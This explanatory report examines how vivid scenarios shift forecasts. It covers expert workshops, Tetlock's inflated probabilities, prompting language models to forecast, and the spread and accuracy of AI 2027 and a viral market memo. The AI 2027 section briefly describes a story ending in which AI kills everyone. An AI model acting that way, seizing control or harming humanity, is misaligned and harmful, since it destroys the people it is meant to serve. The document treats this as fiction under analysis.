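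### Transport experts and films of the future

Phadnis and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to how governments use scenarios. They held three workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The participants, who included company heads, transport executives and government planners, knew that the agencies would use their answers.

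A few days before the workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each of several investments, such as highways and rail lines, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer, and sent a brochure with a detailed story and charts. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need in that future. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in the scenario, vetoed up to three as wasteful, and then answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone watched all the videos, heard how the other groups had voted and why, and answered the questions once more.

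In the second workshop, held at a port, 69.5% of individual judgments had changed by the time the experts had seen all the scenarios, but average confidence was 81.4%, compared with 81.1% before the exercise. In the first workshop, 55.1% of judgments changed and the share in favour of building fell from 80% to 73%, but confidence did not change reliably either.

The 69.5% figure probably overstates the effect of the scenarios. It counts any change in an answer, including a single step on a seven-point confidence scale. People who answer the same question twice, days apart, often give slightly different answers. There was no control group to measure this variation because the agencies needed advice from everyone.

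The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes would not follow the scenarios. After the port experts worked through one scenario, 63% of the changed judgments about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. For investments wasteful in that scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. However, the researchers used the group's own votes to classify investments as useful or wasteful, so part of this result may come from experts wanting to be consistent with how they had just voted.

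Each expert received one of several scenarios by chance, and nobody told them that it was likely. Their advice for the next 30 years still moved towards what suited that scenario. Phadnis and colleagues did not ask the experts how likely they thought their scenario was, so the shift could have come from overestimating its likelihood. It could also have come from learning, if the scenario revealed a use for a rail line that an expert had not considered. Either way, an official who sees only one generated scenario may give different advice from a colleague who sees another.

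The port experts were less likely to change judgments they had been certain about at the start. After one scenario, they changed 37% of these, compared with 71% of all judgments. Certainty can help well-informed experts resist a misleading scenario, but it can also keep badly informed experts from learning from a useful one.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later use. The share of their recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% before the exercise to 50% afterwards, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. This may be the most useful result for planners, since a flexible plan can be adjusted if a forecast is wrong. But the questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, so the experts may have guessed which answer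 the exercise was meant to encourage. The researchers also treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert made about 13, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Experts whose probabilities exceeded 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, made more accurate forecasts than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

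Tetlock also gave some of these experts scenario exercises about the future of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of the Japanese economy. Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first answered simple questions about whether the country would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then judged many specific futures combining election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

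Support theory predicts totals like these because describing an outcome in detail brings to mind more reasons to expect it. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), Tetlock writes that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", so other possibilities become harder to keep in mind.

Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% does not undo the distortion unless the exercise inflated every outcome by the same proportion. Suppose an expert first gives a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. After the exercise, the various ways of breaking up add up to 70% and the ways of staying together to 90%, a total of 160%. Dividing both by 1.6 brings the total back to 100%, but the estimated chance of a break-up is now about 44%, more than double the original, without any new evidence about Canada.

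According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario in Tetlock's exercises raised its judged probability more when the scenario involved change than when things stayed the same, and more for specialists than for people outside their own field. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency in their judgments, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions from the exercise and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

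The totals above 100% are clearly errors, because they would be wrong whatever happened. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because it rests on two topics, and the changes that the experts came to expect did not happen. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995. If they had approved it, raising the probability of a break-up might have seemed accurate.

Tetlock's results show a problem with using one bias to correct another. Foxes already considered many possibilities and least needed more, yet the scenarios influenced them most. Hedgehogs, who were the most overconfident, largely dismissed the scenarios. An organisation that gives everyone the same set of generated scenarios could therefore make its best forecasters worse without changing its most stubborn ones.

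Training may help people use scenarios without this error. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting project in which some participants learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios, with less than an hour of training a year. The scenario training taught participants to consider best and worst cases and to check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their judgment is generally weak, but Collins considers this project's training a rare exception.

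### Language models told to imagine scenarios

Organisations can also ask a language model for the forecast itself. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and a colleague (2025) tested whether telling a model to imagine scenarios first makes it more accurate. They gave four models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 100 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections, conflicts and interest rates. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations, one of which told the models to imagine scenarios in which the event did or did not happen.

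The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

Prompting models to imagine scenarios improved the score by 0.007, too little to distinguish from zero. A simpler analysis put the improvement at 0.012, but this was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of prompts they had tested. In a second study, they added two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. Combining the scenario prompt with a premortem, in which the model explains how the event came to happen or not, made scores worse by 0.004, which was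 also indistinguishable from zero.

The scenario prompt did not raise the models' probabilities either. Their average forecast was 44.4% with it and 45.3% with the plain request. The prompt asked the models to consider both outcomes, whereas people in the imagination experiments usually pictured only one, so the results are not directly comparable.

Prompts that asked the models how often similar events had happened slightly improved forecasts. One that asked for the number out of 100 similar cases improved the score by 0.014, and one that started from the historical frequency improved it by 0.011. Both gains were significant in the simpler analysis but not in the main one. Two other prompts, including one that told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, made forecasts clearly worse.

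Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. Schoenegger and colleagues also asked for only one probability per question. They did not test whether a model's probabilities also add up to more than 100% when it divides an event into many detailed versions and judges each one, as in Tetlock's exercise.

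## Two AI scenarios that reached a mass audience

In the experiments, researchers chose who read a scenario and what they compared it with. Two AI scenarios have spread without those controls, and each drew millions of views. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", published in February 2026, is a fictional financial memo about an economy that AI has wrecked.

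People wrote both scenarios, as far as anyone has reported. *AI 2027* credits its content to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and to Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The memo's preface credits the investor Alap Shah with the question and describes the answer as joint work with Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. The two cases are therefore evidence about vivid scenarios that spread widely, but not about any added effect of AI authorship.

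### The story of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI field. In mid-2025, its rivals and customers try out AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves but often make mistakes. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its methods 50% faster than it could without AI. In mid-2026, the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research into one effort, and its spies plan to steal OpenBrain's best model. Late in 2026, a cheaper version of Agent-1 begins to replace some workers, the stock market is up 30% for the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

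In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods. During that year, the models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humanity survives.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its writers call it a scenario and acknowledge that it depicts one of many possible futures. But it opens with "We predict" and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal, so it is partly a forecast in the form of a story.

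### The title and the authors' own dates

Most of *AI 2027*'s authors expected superhuman AI later than the title suggests. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later still, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Alexander's blog. The announcement suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one with about a 20% chance that events move at least that quickly.

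The team kept the date because 2027 was still the single most likely year, even though the median was later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with a smaller chance for each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 20%, and the median is the end of 2030. A reader who remembers only the title will probably think the story's date is far more likely than the 15% in this example.

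In November 2025, seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the introduction to prevent this misunderstanding. By their own count, almost a million people had visited the website in the first few weeks. US Vice President JD Vance says he has read the report.

### The video

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours retold the story in a video. In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the organisation says it wanted the wider public to join the discussion of fast AI progress. The video walks through the plot, includes an interview with Kokotajlo, and covers some criticisms and counterarguments.

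By December 2025, the video had 8.9 million views. It had taken about nine weeks to make and cost roughly $160,000, including staff time. Viewers had watched for a total of 1.4 million hours, or between nine and ten minutes per view. The average view covered 29% of the video, so many people must have missed much of it, including any counterarguments that came late.

The makers said they had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed anyone's behaviour, and they had not settled on a final measure of success. About 97% of the viewers who rated the video liked it, but people who rate a video they chose to watch are a poor sample of the public. In the comments, critics called the video speculative and alarmist, and some disliked its focus on rivalry between the United States and China. A separate critic complained that it told a story without making an argument.

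Some commenters guessed that the video or its presenter was AI-generated because both seemed too perfect. Film professionals had made it with a real presenter, a rented studio and cinema cameras. In the experiments on altered video, people also suspected AI where there was none. Nobody asked viewers, before or after watching, how likely they thought the events were, so it is unknown whether this suspicion made the story less believable.

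### The case for detail

*AI 2027* was written because its team found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. It gives two main reasons for being concrete. Working through a whole story made the team notice questions and connections they had overlooked, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Concrete claims also let others disagree precisely and check years later who was right. The team invited readers to write competing scenarios and planned to award thousands of dollars for the best ones.

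Lifland acknowledges in the AXRP interview that a vague statement is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but says it can still be valuable to work out a specific, unlikely hypothesis. This is a good defence of writing a detailed scenario and of reading one critically, but it doesn't address what happens when millions of people watch ten minutes of one scenario without seeing the competing ones.

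The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the story depends on a long series of uncertain events, so the chance that all of them happen is tiny. The authors largely agree, since they never claimed the exact sequence was likely. His objection is sound for that sequence, but it is weak against the broader type of scenario, which doesn't require every event in the story. For example, AI could still automate AI research even if China's spies failed to steal anything.

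### The growth curve behind the story

A computational physicist who writes online as titotal criticized the quantitative model offered in support of a step that every version of the story needs. The model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One version used time horizons, meaning the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.

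The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to an ordinary exponential curve, in which the doubling time stays the same, and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the doubling times are 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. They shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them take a limited time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

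The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Titotal pointed out that even an AI model that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecast also used a fixed 10% figure, with no allowance for uncertainty.

The superexponential curve also makes a large disagreement among the forecasters hard to see. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought six weeks would be enough. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the ordinary exponential curve reaches those two thresholds about 28 months apart, but the superexponential curve reaches them only about eight months apart. Both figures leave out the model's adjustment for AI speeding up research. A reader who saw that the forecasters' dates were close could easily mistake the effect of the curve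 for agreement.

Titotal suspected that people took *AI 2027* so seriously because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. That is plausible, since a reader absorbed in a story has little reason to check the code. But nobody has tested whether the charts and appendices made the scenario more convincing.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He accepted some points, dropped one of the arguments for the curve and released a revised model that allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure, though he still disagreed about method. Titotal accepted that the curve could work as an approximation over a short period. The authors later moved further toward the critic's view in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where they call the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge" and give more weight to coding uplift (how much faster software engineers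 work with AI). Lifland adds that the original model's dates had seemed too early to him and that his own later estimate now looks closer to right.

A flawed model can still produce a roughly correct date. Full automation of AI research in 2027 wouldn't show that the curve was sound, and the curve's flaws aren't evidence that automation will take decades. Titotal's critique justifies less confidence in the date, which could be too early or too late.

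### How the milestones compare with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, compares it with what had happened by early 2026. Overall, the predicted quantities were changing at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The table adds two of the predictions for 2026.

| Milestone | In the story or its model | What happened |
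|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, at the rate of late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
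| Coding time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Well short in public models by November 2026 |

The authors averaged within categories first to get 65%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors also graded their own predictions, and one reader complained that a prediction about "frequently" updated models was too vague to grade. Still, few scenarios contain enough numbers to grade.

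By August 2026, the authors estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. They considered the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. Their largest quantitative error was about public attention. The survey figure they had chosen to measure how prominent AI was in people's minds had not risen, despite the scenario's millions of views, although they suspect the survey was a poor measure.

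### New evidence in November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published two conflicting pieces of evidence in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. The story's timetable implied a horizon of about 120 working hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. At the current rate, models would take about eight months to get from 27 hours to 120. The real gap is larger because a model's horizon is shorter at 80% success than at 50%. But the comparison is rough, since METR has changed its set of tasks and companies may have stronger unreleased models.

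Results on tasks that require judgment were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. This matters because the story gives Agent-2 the research judgment of a below-average OpenBrain scientist by January 2027. The August update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched human experts at choosing research directions, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

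The other piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

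Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario that critics had called farfetched. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a chance of under 4%.

The authors' dates have moved in both directions:

- **April 2025:** Kokotajlo's median for superhuman AI was 2028.
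- **Early 2026:** His median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **April 2026:** The same median had moved to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.
- **November 2026:** All of the authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's entire human research team, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

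These forecasts are for different milestones, so they don't show a single forecast moving back and forth. But anyone who had dismissed the story in early 2026 because its authors were retreating from it would have had to reconsider within months. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company whose team had studied the original models and predicted slower progress, had also found the scenario farfetched. A year later, they thought many of the scenario's specific predictions were alarmingly close to reality.

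Others think the latest revision goes too far. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only the automation of AI research. AI might automate that research and still lack the data it needs to outperform experts in other fields. He also thinks additional computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI would account for less of it.

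*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively over the next three years without large increases in computing power, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Because specialists disagree this much, nobody can yet say whether viewers who became more worried in 2025 overestimated the risk.

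Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues have since separated prediction from advice more clearly. In their *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors describe this scenario as a recommendation, "*not* a prediction", though plausible enough to aim for.

### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, optimists about AI are right about the technology, and this ruins the economy. AI agents replace large numbers of white-collar workers, who then stop spending. According to Baseline Crypto's newsletter *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*, unemployment in the scenario reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from a 2026 peak of around 8,000. Software, payments and mortgages are among the industries that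 suffer most.

The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the text "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". It says the aim is to model a possibility that few people had explored, so that readers would be better prepared for unlikely but severe losses. The text gives an invented unemployment rate to one decimal place but no probability for the crisis itself, so readers couldn't tell whether the authors thought the chance was 1% or 30%.

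The memo had over 22 million views on X, according to the newsletter Baseline Crypto. The newsletter called it a "bombshell report" and a "what-if scenario" in the same paragraph, and presented the crisis as a possible opportunity for cryptocurrency investors. This is an example of how other writers can use a scenario that has spread for purposes its authors never had.

### The fall in share prices

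On Monday, 23 February, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points and the S&P 500 by about 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The story's effect is hard to isolate because investors were also reacting to news about tariffs. Fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year, some over cheaper Chinese competition and others over a possible AI bubble. A 1% fall in a day is also common enough to need no special explanation.

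Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors need not have believed its story. Suppose they thought the memo's crisis would leave shares worth 38% less than otherwise. Raising their estimate of its probability by 2.6 percentage points, say from 2% to 4.6%, would then reduce the value of shares by about 1% (0.38 × 2.6 ≈ 1), ignoring the extra return that investors demand for taking risks. A small change in the estimated odds of a very bad outcome could therefore cause a fall that looks like panic in a headline.

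Some investors may have sold without changing their estimate of the risk. An investor who thinks the memo is nonsense but expects it to frighten others can profit by selling first. Share prices therefore reflect both what investors believe and what they expect other investors to do, which makes them a poor measure of perceived risk.

It is also hard to tell whether any rise in the estimated risk was justified. The memo contained an argument as well as a vivid picture, and an investor who had never considered that successful AI might reduce consumer spending could reasonably have raised their estimate after reading it. A plain paragraph describing the same mechanism might have changed that estimate just as much, but it would probably not have drawn 22 million views.

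Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the real "Global Intelligence Crisis" was ignorance of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The rebuttal disputes the memo's account of the economy, which is a separate question from whether the memo moved the market. A trading firm is hardly a neutral judge of a text that was unsettling investors, though that does not make its economics wrong.

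Later price movements cannot show whether the memo or tariffs caused the selling, because every later day brought its own news. A more informative test would compare companies singled out in the memo with similar companies that were not. If the memo caused the selling, the first group should have fallen further on the Monday. If tariffs caused it, companies that depend more on imports should have lost more.

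### The 1938 broadcast

The economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the memo with the panic over *The War of the Worlds*. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. Much of it imitated live news bulletins interrupting a music programme. The next day's newspapers described terrified listeners across the country, and the broadcast became the standard example of fiction mistaken for fact.

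The psychologist Hadley Cantril supported this account in a 1940 book, estimating that about six million people heard the programme and that at least a million of them were frightened or disturbed. But his estimate relied on a survey taken weeks later, after heavy press coverage, so some respondents may have claimed to have heard a programme they had only read about. Listeners who were disturbed by the play also did not necessarily flee their homes.

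Media historians, notably Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, dispute that there was a mass panic. They cite a ratings survey that telephoned about 5,000 households on the evening of the broadcast and found only about 2% listening to it. They argue that newspapers exaggerated scattered reports of frightened listeners, partly because radio was taking their advertising income. Some people certainly were frightened, but the evidence that millions were is poor.

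The comparison is therefore a reason for caution about the memo's effect as well. In 1938, much of what the public knew about the broadcast's effect came from reporters who had a good story to tell, and "fiction sinks the stock market" is a good story too. The difference is that share prices did fall on 23 February, by an amount anyone can look up, but it remains uncertain how much of the fall the memo caused.

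## How strategists and policymakers can use generated scenarios

Few policy teams have time for the exercises and outside comments that went into *AI 2027*, and many now use AI to help write scenarios. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* reports a survey of 167 people who explore possible futures for governments, companies and other organisations. Most already used AI, including for scenario development, and many said it saved them a lot of time. But according to the World Economic Forum, many had doubts about the results, because AI models invent facts and draw on existing knowledge. The respondents came from the networks of three organisations that promote foresight, so the survey probably overstates how common AI use is in the field.

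Some teams use AI to make pictures or hold conversations. Policy Lab (2024), a British government team, used an image model to illustrate ideas from a workshop on the future of the ground beneath Britain. The team valued the model's unpredictability because its images often differed from what people had in mind. At a workshop described in EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026), participants used AI to talk with imagined young citizens of 2040.

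### How Polyscene builds a set of scenarios

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes software that generates a set of contrasting scenarios using automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, instead of a language model. The output is a bare chain of events that someone still has to turn into a story.

The researchers explain the method with a simplified version of the oil scenarios that Shell prepared before the 1973 embargo. The work has four steps:

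1. The analyst lists the events that could happen, what each one requires and what it changes. In the example, war can break out between Israel and Egypt, the United States can resupply Israel, the oil cartel can impose an embargo or split, and the American economy can grow. An embargo requires a united cartel and an earlier resupply.
2. The analyst states what the organisation cares about (here, America's ability to buy oil), which uncertainties should distinguish the scenarios (war or peace, a united or a divided cartel), what each actor wants, and what the organisation already expects.
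3. A script sets the starting situation. In the real applications it reads this from news databases, shipping data and economic figures.
4. The analyst limits the number of events, and the software searches for chains within that limit. It returns one chain for each distinct outcome.

With a limit of three events, the example allows 14 chains, counting the one in which nothing happens. Ten fail because a war or a split in the cartel leads to nothing else. Two more leave America's ability to buy oil unchanged, so they are not useful to Shell. The remaining two are a war followed by a resupply and an embargo, and a cartel split followed by economic growth.

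The software is designed not to rank scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage over strange ones. This also means its output doesn't help users estimate probabilities.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the method on past events, starting from 1 January 2021 and modelling six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. With up to five events per chain, the software produced eight scenarios, which together put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had exchanged strikes or gone to war (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had. Someone who picked five pairs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three.

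That comparison makes the software look better than it is, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 would have done better than random. The researchers also chose the six countries and wrote the rules after the wars had broken out. And a chain can pass every formal test of plausibility but still look far-fetched to a specialist. In one scenario, Iran masses forces against Ukraine and attacks it. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support.

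In the second test, on shipping routes, one scenario was right about the outcome but wrong about the path. It ended with the Suez Canal open and container ships avoiding it, as happened from December 2023. In the scenario, the ships rerouted because of a blockage, which the authorities then cleared. In reality, they rerouted because of attacks on ships in the Red Sea. A manufacturer who prepared for long detours would have been ready, but one who watched only for blockages would have missed the warning signs. The software also missed the European factory shutdowns of January 2024, because a shutdown needed more than five events.

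The analyst's choices also limit the set of scenarios. If the analyst forgets to record that the cartel wants an embargo, the software rejects the embargo chain because the cartel has no motive, and the set would then omit the crisis that made Shell's scenarios famous.

### Scenarios that differ only in their dates

Language models write fluent stories, but the stories won't necessarily differ from one another. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) compared scenarios from three OpenAI models with 1,080 scenarios taken from the reports of public institutions. Each model wrote 1,080 one-sentence scenarios about Europe on 12 topics, such as education and ecology. The GPT-4 scenarios used 2,261 different words and the human-written ones 4,002, although GPT-4's sentences were only slightly shorter.

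The models also failed to distinguish near futures from distant ones. When Kozachek asked GPT-3.5 about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, it gave the same sentence about renewable hydrogen each time. GPT-4 repeated the idea in different words. A team that asked for three scenarios could have received the same one three times with only the dates changed.

Specialists did not recognize which scenarios came from a machine. Kozachek showed samples to 42 people who worked in foresight, AI or language technology. On average, 11 of them classified a human-made scenario correctly and 21 thought a machine had made it, while 19 took a GPT-4 scenario for a human one. They were wrong about the human-made scenarios about two times in three, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps these scenarios, each a single sentence condensed from an official report, read like machine writing. The specialists' impression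 of who wrote a scenario did not indicate its quality.

Much stronger models have replaced all three, and studies that repeat the comparison with current models are hard to find. A team can check its own set of scenarios by borrowing a rule from Polyscene. The team lists the uncertainties that matter, records how each scenario resolves them, and discards any scenario that resolves them the same way as another.

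### What governments and international bodies advise

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five contrasting futures for AI. Its method dates from an earlier set, which started with five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, making 32 combinations. After the incoherent ones were removed, experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. The new set covers six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how far it replaces workers. It also adds an economic boom scenario in which people keep control of most tasks, to balance risks with opportunities.

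The office recommends using the scenarios to test policies, prepare for shocks, give early warning and challenge orthodox thinking. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can compare how different policies would fare. The office says the scenarios are not predictions or mutually exclusive, and that their likelihoods are outside the report's scope. Officials therefore shouldn't give each scenario a 20% probability because there are five of them. If the real future can combine several scenarios, their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

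Even a varied set of scenarios can be too narrow. In the fastest of the five scenarios, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The *AI 2027* team now thinks AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, though other specialists expect this much later. A department that tested its plans only against the official set would have no plan for the earlier date.

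Sarma and colleagues warn against this tendency to plan around comfortable futures. They advise officials to decide in advance which observations would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They also recommend asking forecasters conditional questions. For example, a minister deciding whether to require testing would learn more from asking "How much would mandatory testing change the probability of a major AI accident by 2030?" than from asking only how likely such an accident is.

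In an OECD method for unfamiliar risks, analysts build scenarios only after scanning for weak signals, using sources such as patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI. These scenarios, which the OECD calls "Risk-Worlds", show how a risk might unfold and interact with others. This order gives a scenario some evidence to start from, though the evidence may be hard to interpret. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a review of 129 such scanning exercises, lists interpreting early signals among the difficulties.

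The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) offers a prompt-by-prompt guide to drafting scenarios with a chatbot. It calls the results "fast-food foresight" and warns that they would not be fit for official publications without thorough review. It tells officials to protect confidential information, disclose where and how they used AI, and check for biases, since scenarios should challenge assumptions instead of reinforcing them.

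### Matching the format to the task

Different tasks need different formats. The choices in this table are based on experiments with each format, but nobody has compared all the formats on the same task.

| Task | Suitable format | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden dependencies | A story that staff write with an AI system about their own working day | Have an engineer confirm each dependency |
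| Testing a plan | Several short texts that state causes and conditions | Check that the outcomes really differ |
| Showing what a proposal could look like | A picture, next to one of its possible drawbacks | The picture is no evidence of cost or feasibility |
| Rehearsing a crisis | A simulation or video that pauses for decisions | Keep the copy from circulating as a real recording |
| Estimating a probability | No scenario: a precise question with a deadline, past frequencies and independent estimates | Collect the estimates before anyone sees a film |

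Scenarios are good for revealing dependencies. People who wrote with the As-If Machine, for example, noticed how much they relied on satellites. Once somebody has named a dependency, an official can check it, even if the story that revealed it was unlikely. A plan that fails in a scenario because two agencies share one backup generator has a real weakness, even if that scenario never happens.

Estimating probabilities needs a different process, although AI can help there too. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which people's forecasts became 23% more accurate when a language model assisted them. The model supported their forecasting instead of giving them a story to read.

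### Checking a change in judgment

Suppose that a ministry's risk team considers whether the AI agents that balance the national power grid share a dangerous flaw, which one faulty update could trigger. The team puts the probability of such a flaw at 5%. It then watches a generated video in which an update blacks out a city in winter and a hospital runs short of fuel for its generators. Afterwards, the team puts the probability at 12%. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

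The video gave the team one new fact, that AI agents at a foreign grid operator shut down three substations after an update last year. The team thinks they would be twice as likely to see such an incident if the flaw exists than if it doesn't, say 40% compared with 20%.

Bayes' rule gives the change that this fact justifies. In 1,000 situations like this one, the flaw would exist in 50 and be absent in 950. The team would observe an incident in 20 of the 50 and in 190 of the 950. Of the 210 situations with an incident, 20 would involve the flaw, which is about 9.5%. The same calculation is shorter with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

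odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/19 × 2 = 2/19, or a probability of 2/21 ≈ 9.5%

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the fact is if the flaw exists than if it doesn't. To justify raising the estimate from 5% to 12%, the ratio would have to be about 2.6. The new fact accounts for 4.5 of the seven points, and the other 2.5 need another explanation.

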